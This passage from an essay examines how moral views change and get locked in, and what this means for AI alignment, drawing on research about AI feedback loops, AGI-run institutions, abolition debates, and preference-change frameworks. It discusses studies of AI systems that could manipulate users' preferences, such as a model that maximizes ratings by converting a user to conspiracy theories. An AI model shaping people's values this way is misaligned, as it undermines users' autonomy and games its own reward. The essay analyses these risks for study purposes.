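With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, but how weak it is depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If it gives each of its $n$ users a weight of $1/n$, $n$ cancels out and the condition becomes $h > 1$, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The result is also hard to apply to morals, where people disagree about whether there is a right answer.

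The researchers also simulated the loop with a small language model, which played 100 people with different opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an expert whose opinions came only from the group. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions ended up close together near one end of the range. People simulated by a single model may converge more readily than real people would, so this is weak evidence about human society.

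For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis is right, this variety should fall over time, and fall faster once a new version of the model has learned from more recent human data.

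Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could study. To check that this didn't come from different people joining, they followed the most active 1 percent of users. Among these users, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance.

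Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might also have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for a narrower range of them. The study measured which ideas people brought up, not what they believed, and two people who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views. The data fit a feedback loop, but they don't show that anyone's moral views became harder to change.

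### Institutions that outlive their founders

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve values for far longer than this, because an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

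Their argument starts with how an institution could keep a record of its goals. Laws and scriptures leave out most of what their writers thought, so later readers have to guess how to apply them to new cases. An AI could store a far more detailed account of what the founders thought and give answers about cases they never considered. Computers can copy data and correct errors in it almost perfectly, and copies kept in many places would survive any local disaster.

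The institution would also have to keep acting on those goals. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they eventually retire or die. AI systems could replace them if developers had learned to give AI the goals they intended. These systems might still change as they learned from experience, so the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever a difficult question came up, or put the question to many copies and follow the majority.

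Finally, the institution would have to defend itself, which Finnveden and colleagues think it could do if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up. States have usually fallen to invasion, rebellion, changes of leadership or new technology. An institution with no foreign rivals and no need for human soldiers would face fewer of these threats.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that writes a constitution and builds an AI to enforce it. The original AI could check its successors for changes in their goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, rather than leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Much longer human lives could have a similar effect by keeping the same people in power.

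Moral views could also be locked in without an immortal ruler. MacAskill extends Planck's remark about funerals to morality. If moral progress depends on newcomers forming their own views, it could end once people can choose the newcomers' values. Most new minds might be AI systems, whose values their makers would design, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's values too. Generations could then replace one another forever without changing average opinion, because each would start with the same views as the last.

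The technology for permanent control needn't exist at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". But this works only if the government also becomes more secure at each stage. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, it would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten, which would cover about 10,000 years.

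Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that such stability is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose it. They are also less certain about keeping an AI's goals fixed than about storing them. They add that institutions that kept reflecting on ethics might all reach similar values wherever they began, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve their original values. MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects of this kind, because powerful people have so often tried to keep their power.

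### Why views might keep moving

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. He describes an earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

AI models might seem less likely than people to keep a society's moral views from changing, because today's models are soon replaced. During the year covered by WildChat, its users used three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and three of GPT-4, while a human generation takes decades to turn over.

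But a new model isn't a new generation in Mannheim's sense. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are closely related because developers train them on the web, either directly or through the output of other models. A replacement may therefore have many of the old model's views. If a company also transfers a user's stored history to the new model, the same record of past values carries over. The effect of replacement depends on how much the values change from one version to the next, and frequent replacement doesn't guarantee any change.

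AI could also speed up moral change. Finnveden and colleagues note that farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. AI that accelerated invention could unsettle moral views in similar ways. They add that people who live through rapid change may react by wanting stronger institutions to protect themselves, and that those institutions might be hard to remove.

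A model with fixed views can also push some people toward change. Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training on human ratings moved models closer to the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and further from those of older and religious people. Such a model would tend to draw an older religious user toward newer views, at least until public opinion moved past the model's own.

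Some values may also be harder to lock in than others. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept that values can become fixed for a very long time, but doubt that this will happen to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. It would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and most people care much more about themselves, those close to them and the near future. Values that favor one's own family or nation don't face the same obstacle, so this argument gives little reason to worry less about lock-in in general.

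Persson and Savulescu also discuss what MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". A society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to leave room for values to improve. But a tolerant society also gives its opponents room to organize, and if they win, they may lock in something much worse.

### Fixed rules and changing people

Even if an AI's moral rules never changed, people might not keep the values behind them. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), Ao and Wu study a population in which people use AI agents to deal with one another. "Conditional cooperators" want to cooperate if they expect the other person to, while selfish people always prefer to cheat. People can't see which type the other person is, but they can see which AI that person uses. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one leaves the choice to its user.

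In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, so they get an extra 3 from it. Without AI, they cooperate only if at least half the population is like them.

Suppose that only 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, everyone cheats and gets a payoff of 1. With AI, the model implies that 70 percent of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, because it proves that they will cooperate. Everyone is then better off, but selfish people gain the most. They get 2.1, because they can cheat anyone who uses the moral AI, while conditional cooperators get about 1.3 on average, leaving out the extra value they place on cooperating.

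Ao and Wu assume that the more successful kind of person becomes more common over time, perhaps because newcomers copy people who do well. Nobody in the model changes their mind, so this resembles generational replacement. As conditional cooperators fall from 40 percent of the population toward one sixth, fewer people want the moral AI. At one sixth, nobody uses it any longer and everyone cheats again. Although the AI's rules stayed the same, they reduced the number of people who cared about cooperation.

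This is a theoretical result, and there is no evidence yet that real AI agents have such an effect. The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people then do no better than conditional cooperators, and the decline in cooperative values stops. But other outcomes are also possible, in which selfish people still do better and cooperative values may keep declining.

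## Does it matter how a moral view wins?

In Ao and Wu's model, cooperative values die out even though nobody argues against them. Few of us would take that as evidence that selfishness was right. But if an argument had persuaded people to stop cooperating, we would at least want to know what it was.

So the way a view spreads may be evidence about whether it is right. How strong the evidence is depends on how much the route favors right views over wrong ones:

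$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{won})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{won})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{won}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{won}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose we initially give a view a 50 percent chance of being right. If right views win 60 percent of public debates and wrong ones 40 percent, learning that this view won should raise our confidence to 60 percent. If right and wrong views win equally often by some other route, learning that the view won that way should leave our confidence at 50 percent.

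Nobody can measure these percentages without first deciding which views are right, which is the question at issue. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes avoiding this circularity by looking at how the norms changed. If a society changed its norms by learning something, we have reason to think the new norms are better. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, compare this to medicine, where we trust a drug more if it passed a double-blind trial, because we know which mistakes such trials prevent.

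Some philosophers also define moral progress partly by how a change happens. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell discuss the roughly fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates since 1450. If killings fell at first only because kings punished murderers and trade made peace profitable, the world improved, but this early fall wasn't moral progress in their "robust" sense, which requires people to use or improve moral capacities such as moral reasoning and sympathy. They also accept a weaker sense, and the choice between the two makes no difference to the people who escaped being murdered. It is more important to ask whether the way a view wins is evidence for it, because the answer could change what we believe.

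### What argument can filter out

A man who stops eating pork after learning how farmers keep pigs can say why he changed. Other people can then check whether he has the facts right and whether they matter. Someone who says only that he grew up in a vegetarian family has explained his view without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

Unlike someone raised as a vegetarian, he has also lived with both views. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) suggests a "Millian test" for moral change, after John Stuart Mill, based on which way of living people prefer once they have tried both. Sauer knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is close to a counterexample, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon moved to restore it in 1802. But the people who had been enslaved had also tried both conditions, and in Saint-Domingue they defeated the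 French army and founded Haiti, so the result of the test depends on whom we ask. The test also becomes impossible once generational replacement has removed everyone who has tried both.

Mill's case for debate in *On Liberty* starts from human error. He observes that people admit they are fallible in general but rarely guard against mistakes, and that they place unlimited trust in opinions everyone around them shares. Someone who has heard the objections to a view and can answer them has better reason to trust it.

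In the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal moral debate, as *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) describes it, everyone the decision might affect takes part, has the best available facts, and regards the others with sympathy and as equals. A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such conversations. Each condition guards against a particular kind of mistake. The first, for example, prevents people from approving an arrangement because the people it harms are absent from the debate.

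Anderson's work on slavery shows what can go wrong when people reason about a group they are isolated from. Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, recounts one of Anderson's cases, the French philosopher Condorcet, who believed that universal human rights ruled out slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to handle freedom responsibly. His principle was sound, but he was isolated from enslaved people and made up the facts about them.

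White abolitionists made a similar mistake after emancipation. When freed people refused to work long hours on plantations, many whites concluded that they were lazy. In fact, the freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They were trying to be their own bosses, which white people admired in one another. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States partly corrected such beliefs by contesting the terms of their work. They won more freedom than many white abolitionists, reasoning from first principles, would have given them.

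"Argument" in this account includes strikes, escapes and boycotts, because Anderson thinks powerful people seldom listen while they can still enforce their wishes. This makes the account more realistic but weakens it as a test. A strike gives useful evidence of what the strikers want and how much they will risk for it, but whether it succeeds depends largely on how badly the employer needs them.

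### When argument fails

Mill argues in *The Subjection of Women* that losing arguments can strengthen an opinion based on feeling, because each loss persuades the people who hold it that the feeling must have some deeper ground. An opinion based on reasoning may instead weaken when someone refutes the reasoning.

American slaveholders had money at stake as well as feelings. In Anderson's account of the debate over slavery, abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but these principles settled very little because slaveholders could accept both and deny that they applied to slavery.

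People also accept bad arguments. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people moved toward deontology or utilitarianism depending on which chatbot they happened to get. The two theories give opposite answers to many dilemmas, so if those dilemmas have right answers, at least one group must have moved away from them.

Even British abolition, a favorite example of successful moral argument, may not be a clear case. Tam argues that many Britons already thought slavery was wrong before the campaign began in 1787, and that the campaign succeeded by persuading them that the slave trade disgraced Britain. Appeals to national honor served a good cause here, but they have also led to wars. The campaign also fell short of Anderson's own standard, since most of the people who signed petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies could not take part as equals.

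Self-interest also helped the antislavery cause in the United States. According to *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, the fear that rich slave owners would buy up the best land swayed more white Northerners than arguments about the suffering of enslaved people did.

Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that we have no idea how much moral progress has come from reasoning. They examine experiments that supporters of moral reasoning cite, in which people judged whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In one of these, changing the order of the cases moved an average judgment by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than going from "slavery is just" to "slavery is unjust." Small shifts could add up over a lifetime, but only if people reason about moral questions often and the shifts last. Rehren and Blunden knew of no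 studies that had established either condition, and the two-week chatbot experiments don't settle the matter.

They also point out that a few people may reason their way to a new view while everyone else adopts it because of prestige, law or the wish to fit in. The number of people who hold the view is then poor evidence that it is right, because a million people who copied ten thinkers add little to what those ten found out.

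A deeper objection is that the rules of a good debate already assume a moral view. Blunden and Lane point out that Anderson and Kitcher both require us to give equal weight to everyone affected. This requirement assumes *moral universalism*, the view that all human beings have equal moral status because they are human. A slaveholder would have rejected the rules for the same reason that he rejected abolition. So the method can't show someone who firmly rejects equality that equality is right, though it can still help people who accept equality find their other mistakes.

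Without that assumption, learning and problem-solving can serve any purpose. Sauer notes that the officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942 were also drawing on experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of Jews. Sauer is criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines progress as a kind of learning process. Kitcher could reply that Wannsee was nothing like an ideal conversation because the victims had no say. That reply works only because Kitcher's rules require equality as well as learning.

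### The case for new generations

If people with a stake in an old arrangement can't judge it fairly, perhaps people without one can. The philosopher Hannah Arendt used *natality* to mean the human capacity to start something new, which each birth brings into the world. She wrote that humans "are not born in order to die but in order to begin" (quoted in Plough's *Editors' Picks*, 2023).

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, applied the idea to longer lives. In the extreme case, a world without death would have to be a world without youth. Jonas thought no amount of experience could replace "seeing the world for the first time and with new eyes," which might be mankind's safeguard against boredom and routine. He was defending wonder and spontaneity, but did not claim that the young are more often right about morals.

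That conclusion follows only if newcomers also have less reason to deceive themselves. A sixty-year-old planter who admits that slavery is wrong must also admit that he has done wrong for forty years. His grandson has no such past to admit, but he may expect to inherit the plantation, which gives him a financial reason to defend slavery. Newcomers are most impartial about practices they haven't taken part in and don't stand to profit from.

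Buchanan and Powell offer another reason to expect moral progress from new generations. In their theory, as Rehren and Blunden summarize it, people's moral psychology adapts to their surroundings, and safer places with less disease favor moral progress. Someone who grows up without fear of outsiders is freer to take their interests seriously. A cohort raised in peace might therefore recognize claims that its grandparents, raised during a war, had dismissed. The theory also implies that progress can reverse, since a cohort that grows up amid violence or epidemics may become less willing to include outsiders. The effect of generational replacement would then depend on how safe each cohort's childhood had been, and we would need a further argument that safety helps people see moral questions clearly.

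### What a funeral doesn't prove

Generational replacement can remove a moral view without anyone having answered the arguments for it. Those arguments are as good or bad after the last believer dies as they were before. Younger people may never have heard them, so their agreement is evidence of little more than a similar upbringing.

People who inherit a correct moral view may also fail to understand it or act on it. Mill, in *On Liberty, Part 2*, describes doctrines that survive as "dead beliefs", which don't affect people's imagination, feelings or understanding. His example is Christians who call the teachings of the New Testament sacred but hardly ever judge their own conduct by them. A generation that inherits a belief in equality in this way may have trouble defending it against new arguments. This is a reason to teach children the arguments for a view as well as the view itself.

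### Slavery attacked and slavery defended

Two changes of opinion from the same period let us test both routes. Between the 1780s and the 1830s, the British public turned against slavery. Over roughly the next two decades, many white Southerners in the United States moved toward defending it. Earlier leaders such as Thomas Jefferson had called slavery an evil while they owned people. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good", and by the 1850s the writer George Fitzhugh was arguing that enslaved workers were better off than free ones.

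Both British abolitionists and the defenders of slavery tried to persuade people with pamphlets, sermons and quotations from the Bible. Both views also passed to the young. A Briton who turned 21 in 1833 had grown up with the campaign against slavery, while a white Southerner who turned 21 in 1858 had grown up hearing that slavery was good for everyone. No surveys measured how much persuasion and generational replacement each contributed in either place. But either process could spread either view, so we can't infer that a view is right from the fact that people argued for it successfully or that the young came to hold it.

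The British debate, however, came much closer to Kitcher's conditions than the Southern one, though it still fell well short of them. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Southern authorities suppressed antislavery writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to discuss antislavery petitions. In Britain both sides could publish, and readers could buy the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved. Someone who knew only these facts about the two societies would have some reason to trust the British conclusion more.

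That reason is much weaker than the direct case against slavery, which rests on what slavery does to the people enslaved. How a view won matters more as evidence when the direct arguments are harder to judge and we might be making the kind of mistake Condorcet made. In those cases, we can ask who had no say in the debate and which facts nobody checked.

### Are modern values drifting?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks modern values are changing by a process we have no reason to trust. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) argues that rapid changes in cultural norms come mostly from cultural evolution and "are not mostly driven by reason." In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he remarks that to old people, even their society's deepest values seem to have changed since they were young.

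*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines the reasoning. Competition between cultures once mattered more than change within them, because cultures whose norms left them hungry or defenseless tended to disappear. Over the last couple of centuries, many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, and famine and war kill fewer people. Norms still change within each culture, but selection against harmful changes is now much weaker.

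This could matter even if most changes are small. Suppose a norm starts where it serves a society best and moves one step in a random direction every generation. It would typically be about 5 steps from its starting point after 25 generations and about 10 after 100. If selection undid a fifth of that distance in each generation, the norm would typically stay within 2 steps of its starting point, however long the process lasted.

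Hanson judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself, and low birth rates are his main example of failure. In *Our Big Oops*, he answers people who don't care whether their values are adaptive in this sense. Cultures with maladaptive values die out, he argues, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. He expects that small groups with high birth rates could eventually replace today's dominant culture, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire after growing quickly for three centuries. But once these groups were rich and peaceful, their values would start to drift too.

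One reply is that a moral view can survive without being right. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many successful societies, but even if it had helped them survive, that would not have made it right. Hanson's point about descendants is good advice for anyone who wants their values to last, but it doesn't help us decide which values should last.

Values also probably don't change at random. American acceptance of same-sex relations rose among people of all ages for more than two decades, which random steps would be unlikely to produce. People tend to adopt norms that fit what they already believe, so some selection continues within a culture. But a norm can fit a society's other beliefs and still be harmful, so this only partly answers Hanson.

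Blunden and Lane provide evidence that at least one modern value, universalism, is useful. They argue that universalist norms help large groups of strangers cooperate because they extend trust and fair treatment beyond relatives and allies. The benefit is greatest when people hold these norms for their own sake, since someone who treats strangers fairly only when it benefits them is less reliable. If they are right, the spread of universalism isn't a loss of adaptive values, though this doesn't address Hanson's worry about births. Their argument also doesn't show that universalism is true, and they claim only that it gives us reason for confidence in using the idea.

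Hanson gives a good reason not to treat a value as better just because it is newer, but he hasn't shown that older values were better, except at keeping societies going.

### Does the answer depend on whether there are moral facts?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the process by which a moral view wins is like a criminal trial. A fair trial is more likely to reach the right verdict, but it doesn't change whether the defendant committed the crime. Similarly, a careful debate can reach a false conclusion, and a view may be true even if it won through a worse process.

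Some realists think history supports their view. Michael Huemer argues that societies around the world have moved toward liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths. Mill similarly expected people to keep rediscovering truths of any kind, even after persecution had wiped them out. The history of slavery fits this badly. According to 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown finds that people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but that a lasting and successful movement against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If moral truth were easy to discover, we would expect several such movements. Critics of Huemer also suggest that people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, or because prosperity makes empathy easier, either of which could happen whether or not those values were true.

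Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel, but they disagree about what follows. On one reading of Kitcher, the right procedure creates moral progress rather than discovering it, just as a fair coin toss makes it fair for the winner to go first. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* calls this "pure proceduralism". For a pure proceduralist, how a view wins matters more than it does for anyone else, because nothing outside the procedure could show that the result was wrong.

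That creates a problem when people have learned not to complain. If women in some society accept that public life isn't for them, nobody raises the subject, and even a fair conversation may leave the restriction in place. Kitcher calls this "false consciousness" and recommends that societies review such restrictions from time to time even if nobody objects. Replacement alone wouldn't help, because girls would grow up learning to accept the same restriction.

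Other anti-realists think moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe facts, so how a view won can't be evidence that it is true. They can still call abolition an improvement by their own values, and they can prefer open argument to manipulation because they value honesty and independence. But they can't say the winning view was more accurate. If a slaveholder judged us by his values, these anti-realists would have to answer by defending their own.

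### Which self should judge?

A similar problem arises within one life. Suppose a woman who enjoys being childless is deciding whether to adopt. If she adopts, she may come to value family life above everything she cares about now. Should she decide by her present values or by the ones she expects to have?

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such choices *transformative*, because the experience changes what people value and they can't know beforehand what it will be like. A person facing such a choice therefore can't simply compare how good their life would be with the experience and without it. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

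Pettigrew, who faced this choice about adoption, proposes that a person should decide as if they were a group of past, present and future selves with different values. In the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the way to combine them is a weighted average:

$$U(\text{option}) = w_1U_1(\text{option}) + w_2U_2(\text{option}) + \dots$$

Each $U$ is how highly one self values the option, and each $w$ is the weight that self receives.

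In a hypothetical version of the woman's choice, she now rates life without a child at 8 out of 10 and life as a parent at 4. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 3. With equal weight on her current and future ratings, adopting scores 6.5 and not adopting scores 5.5, so she should adopt. But the parent who gives those future ratings will exist only if she adopts. If she doesn't, her future self may still rate childlessness at 8. Using that self's rating instead of the parent's to score the childless option raises its score to 8, so she should not adopt. The result depends on the weights and on which possible selves' ratings are counted.

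Future approval is therefore weak evidence when the choice itself would produce it. People who took a pill that made them cruel and glad to be cruel would also approve of having taken it. But present values shouldn't always prevail either, since people who always followed them could never learn that they had been wrong. The reasons for a change help to distinguish the pill's effect from the correction of a mistake. A parent may be able to point to something about children that she hadn't understood before, while the person who took the pill can say only that cruelty now feels good.

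A society's cohorts are like a person's successive selves, except that they are separate people. Parents who choose their children's schooling also help choose the values by which those children will later judge it. If the children approve of it as adults, that shows little by itself, because they might also have approved of a different schooling. Their approval is better evidence if they met people who lived by other values, heard the objections to their own, and could have changed their minds.

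## Which kind of change should AI alignment protect?

People who work on AI alignment try to make AI systems act on the right goals and values. If a society's moral views change, they have to decide whether its AI systems should change too, and the answer may depend on how the views changed.

Developers could keep AI from interfering while people revise their own views. They could give a model's instructions an expiry date, so that each generation has to write new ones. They could have the model follow public opinion however it changes, or they could fix a few limits permanently and leave everything else open to change.

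### Leaving people to revise their own views

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published principles that restrict how their models may influence people. OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine people's autonomy. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asks its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda.

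Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it says it generally prefers to give its model Claude good values and judgment. By good values it means real care and practical wisdom, not "a fixed set" of correct answers. It also asks Claude not to manipulate people and to give balanced information on contested political questions.

A rule against manipulation needs a way to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it happened, without first asking whether the new values are better. She considers a change legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it.

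Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to it. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. The third watches the jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting. Ammann accepts the first person's change and rejects the cult's methods, but finds the algorithm's influence hard to classify. Nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the viewer never set out to learn about jazz.

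The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann illustrates the second requirement, which is easy to overlook, with a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. A human reviewer might realize while reading applications that the company needs a different kind of person, whereas the AI keeps applying the criteria it started with. Similarly, an assistant that efficiently served its user's stated values could leave her fewer chances to discover new ones.

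A major advantage of this approach is that developers don't need to know which moral views are right, but it leaves gaps. In the British experiments, models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. If the claims are true, it is hard to call this manipulation, so a persuader could shift millions of opinions without breaking the rule. Requiring balance would limit this more, but it would bind only the companies that adopt it, and OpenAI lets developers and users override many of its guidelines. A rule that protects revision also gives little guidance to an AI tutor teaching children, who often have no earlier view to revise.

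### Whose preferences should count?

A more basic problem arises once an AI can influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants to eat better and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food, and the assistant can't obey both instructions.

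Developers usually train a system to maximize a score such as

$$\text{score} = \sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $R_\theta$ is how highly a person with preferences $\theta$ rates it. If preferences never change, there is only one $\theta$. If they do change, someone has to choose which $\theta$ to use, and most training methods make that choice without stating it.

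Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one, he rates it −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates each later theory +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third theory, so maximizing the total favors converting him. Bob would object to the conversion beforehand and approve of it afterward, so someone has to decide which of his ratings count.

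Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find a serious cost in every one.

| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Their preferences at the start | The AI can hold people to views they would have left behind |
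| The preferences they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on those, and may still influence them badly |
| Their preferences at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of those preferences unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences now, ignoring the future | The AI is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
| One set of preferences that someone judges correct | Someone has to make that judgment |
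| All the preferences they could come to have, each of which must rate the AI as at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that counts only the preferences people start with can still have a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one after he had come to hate it.

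Regular retraining may not solve the problem either. If developers ask Bob what he wants after a system has led him to believe conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more of them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept an AI that does very little or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

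### Letting old instructions expire

Another approach would give AI something like generational turnover by making its instructions expire. Jefferson argued for a similar limit on laws in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789). He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that the earth belongs to the living, so no society can make a perpetual constitution or even a perpetual law.

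To work out how long a law could last, Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a stable society with 23,994 births a year and 348,417 people over 21 at any time. Half of those adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most living adults would have had no say in the law, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right."

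Longer lives would slow generational replacement. In the earlier model, where everyone reaches adulthood at 18 and dies at 78, half the adults are dead after 30 years. If people lived to 138, that would take 60 years.

A developer could apply Jefferson's rule to the principles it writes for a model, to the ratings it trains the model on, and to an assistant's record of what its user believes. Each would lapse on a set date unless people renewed it. But 19 years would be far too long for the ratings, because if they arrived at a steady rate, the average rating in use would be nine and a half years old.

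Developers can change a model's principles whenever they like, but an expiry date would prompt a review without anyone having to campaign for one. Jefferson drew the same distinction for laws. He argued that a power of repeal is not equivalent to an expiry date, because the people can't easily assemble, their representatives serve them badly, and factions and private interests get in the way. Chatbot users are even less organized than voters, and a company may have commercial reasons to leave a popular model alone.

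In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison objected that constant revision would encourage factions and deprive a government of the respect that comes with age. He also warned that there might be a period with no government, because the obstacles to repealing a law would also make it hard to renew one. An AI whose principles had lapsed could be more dangerous than one with outdated principles. Developers would therefore need a fallback, such as keeping the old principles in force but limiting what the model may do until they agree on new ones.

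Madison also pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as debts. He meant public works and wars of defense, but the point also applies to morals. Laws against slavery are one such improvement, and we wouldn't want them to lapse because a vote to renew them came too late.

Madison's own solution was tacit assent, which treats people as agreeing to a law if they don't object. This would be a poor rule for AI. Few people know what principles their chatbot follows, and those who have used it for years may have no objection because it shaped their views.

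The same problem undermines expiry dates. Members of a new cohort who grew up with the model as a tutor may simply repeat what it taught them. Learning from several tutors that disagree, or spending part of their schooling without AI, might help them form their own views.

Even independent newcomers may have worse values than the people they replace. The US Constitution took effect in 1789, so under Jefferson's rule it would have lapsed in 1808, 1827 and 1846. Many white Southerners became more willing to defend slavery between 1827 and 1846, and they might have demanded stronger protection for it when the Constitution lapsed in 1846.

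### Following change as it happens

A model could keep learning from people as they change instead of waiting for a renewal date. *ProgressGym* tests this over nine centuries, using its historical models to stand in for the people of each century. In one test, an AI has to keep up with their changing values, and in another, it has to predict the values of later centuries. In a third, the simulated people also learn from the AI, so an AI that repeats old views can slow their progress. This third test imitates the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues later looked for in real conversations.

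Systems that also forecast where the ratings were heading weren't reliably better than systems that learned only from the latest century's ratings, even when the task was to anticipate later values. With one standard training method, the best forecasting system scored 29.5 and the best system without forecasts scored 23.3. With another method, the scores were 31.3 and 31.7.

The researchers call these results exploratory. They found that the historical models reflected past values only to a limited extent, probably in part because Llama 3, the model they started from, was already trained on modern text. Nearly all the historical documents are also in English.

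They describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. But the test of anticipation gives an AI credit for being close to the values of later centuries, which in effect treats later values as better. That works well for the abolition of slavery, because we know the outcome and approve of it. While a change is still under way, we don't know how it will end or whether we will approve of the result. If we extend the recent fall in American support for laws against anti-gay discrimination in a straight line, support drops from 68 percent in 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. A model trained on that forecast would shift its values in advance of a decline that may not continue.

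More recent proposals concentrate on individual users. Kanwal and Tran (2026) want developers to manage how a person's preferences develop over time, so that they stay coherent and grounded. Tomašev and colleagues build on this work and propose *adaptive alignment*, in which an assistant loosens its hold when its user has fallen behind. The strength of the assistant's pull toward the user's recorded values, $\alpha$, would now change at each step:

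$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t - \eta\,\alpha_t d_t^2 + \rho(\alpha_{\text{target}} - \alpha_t)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the user's values and the values that suit current conditions, $\eta$ is how strongly the assistant reacts to that distance, and $\rho$ is how quickly its pull returns to the normal level, $\alpha_{\text{target}}$. If $d$ stays constant, the pull settles at

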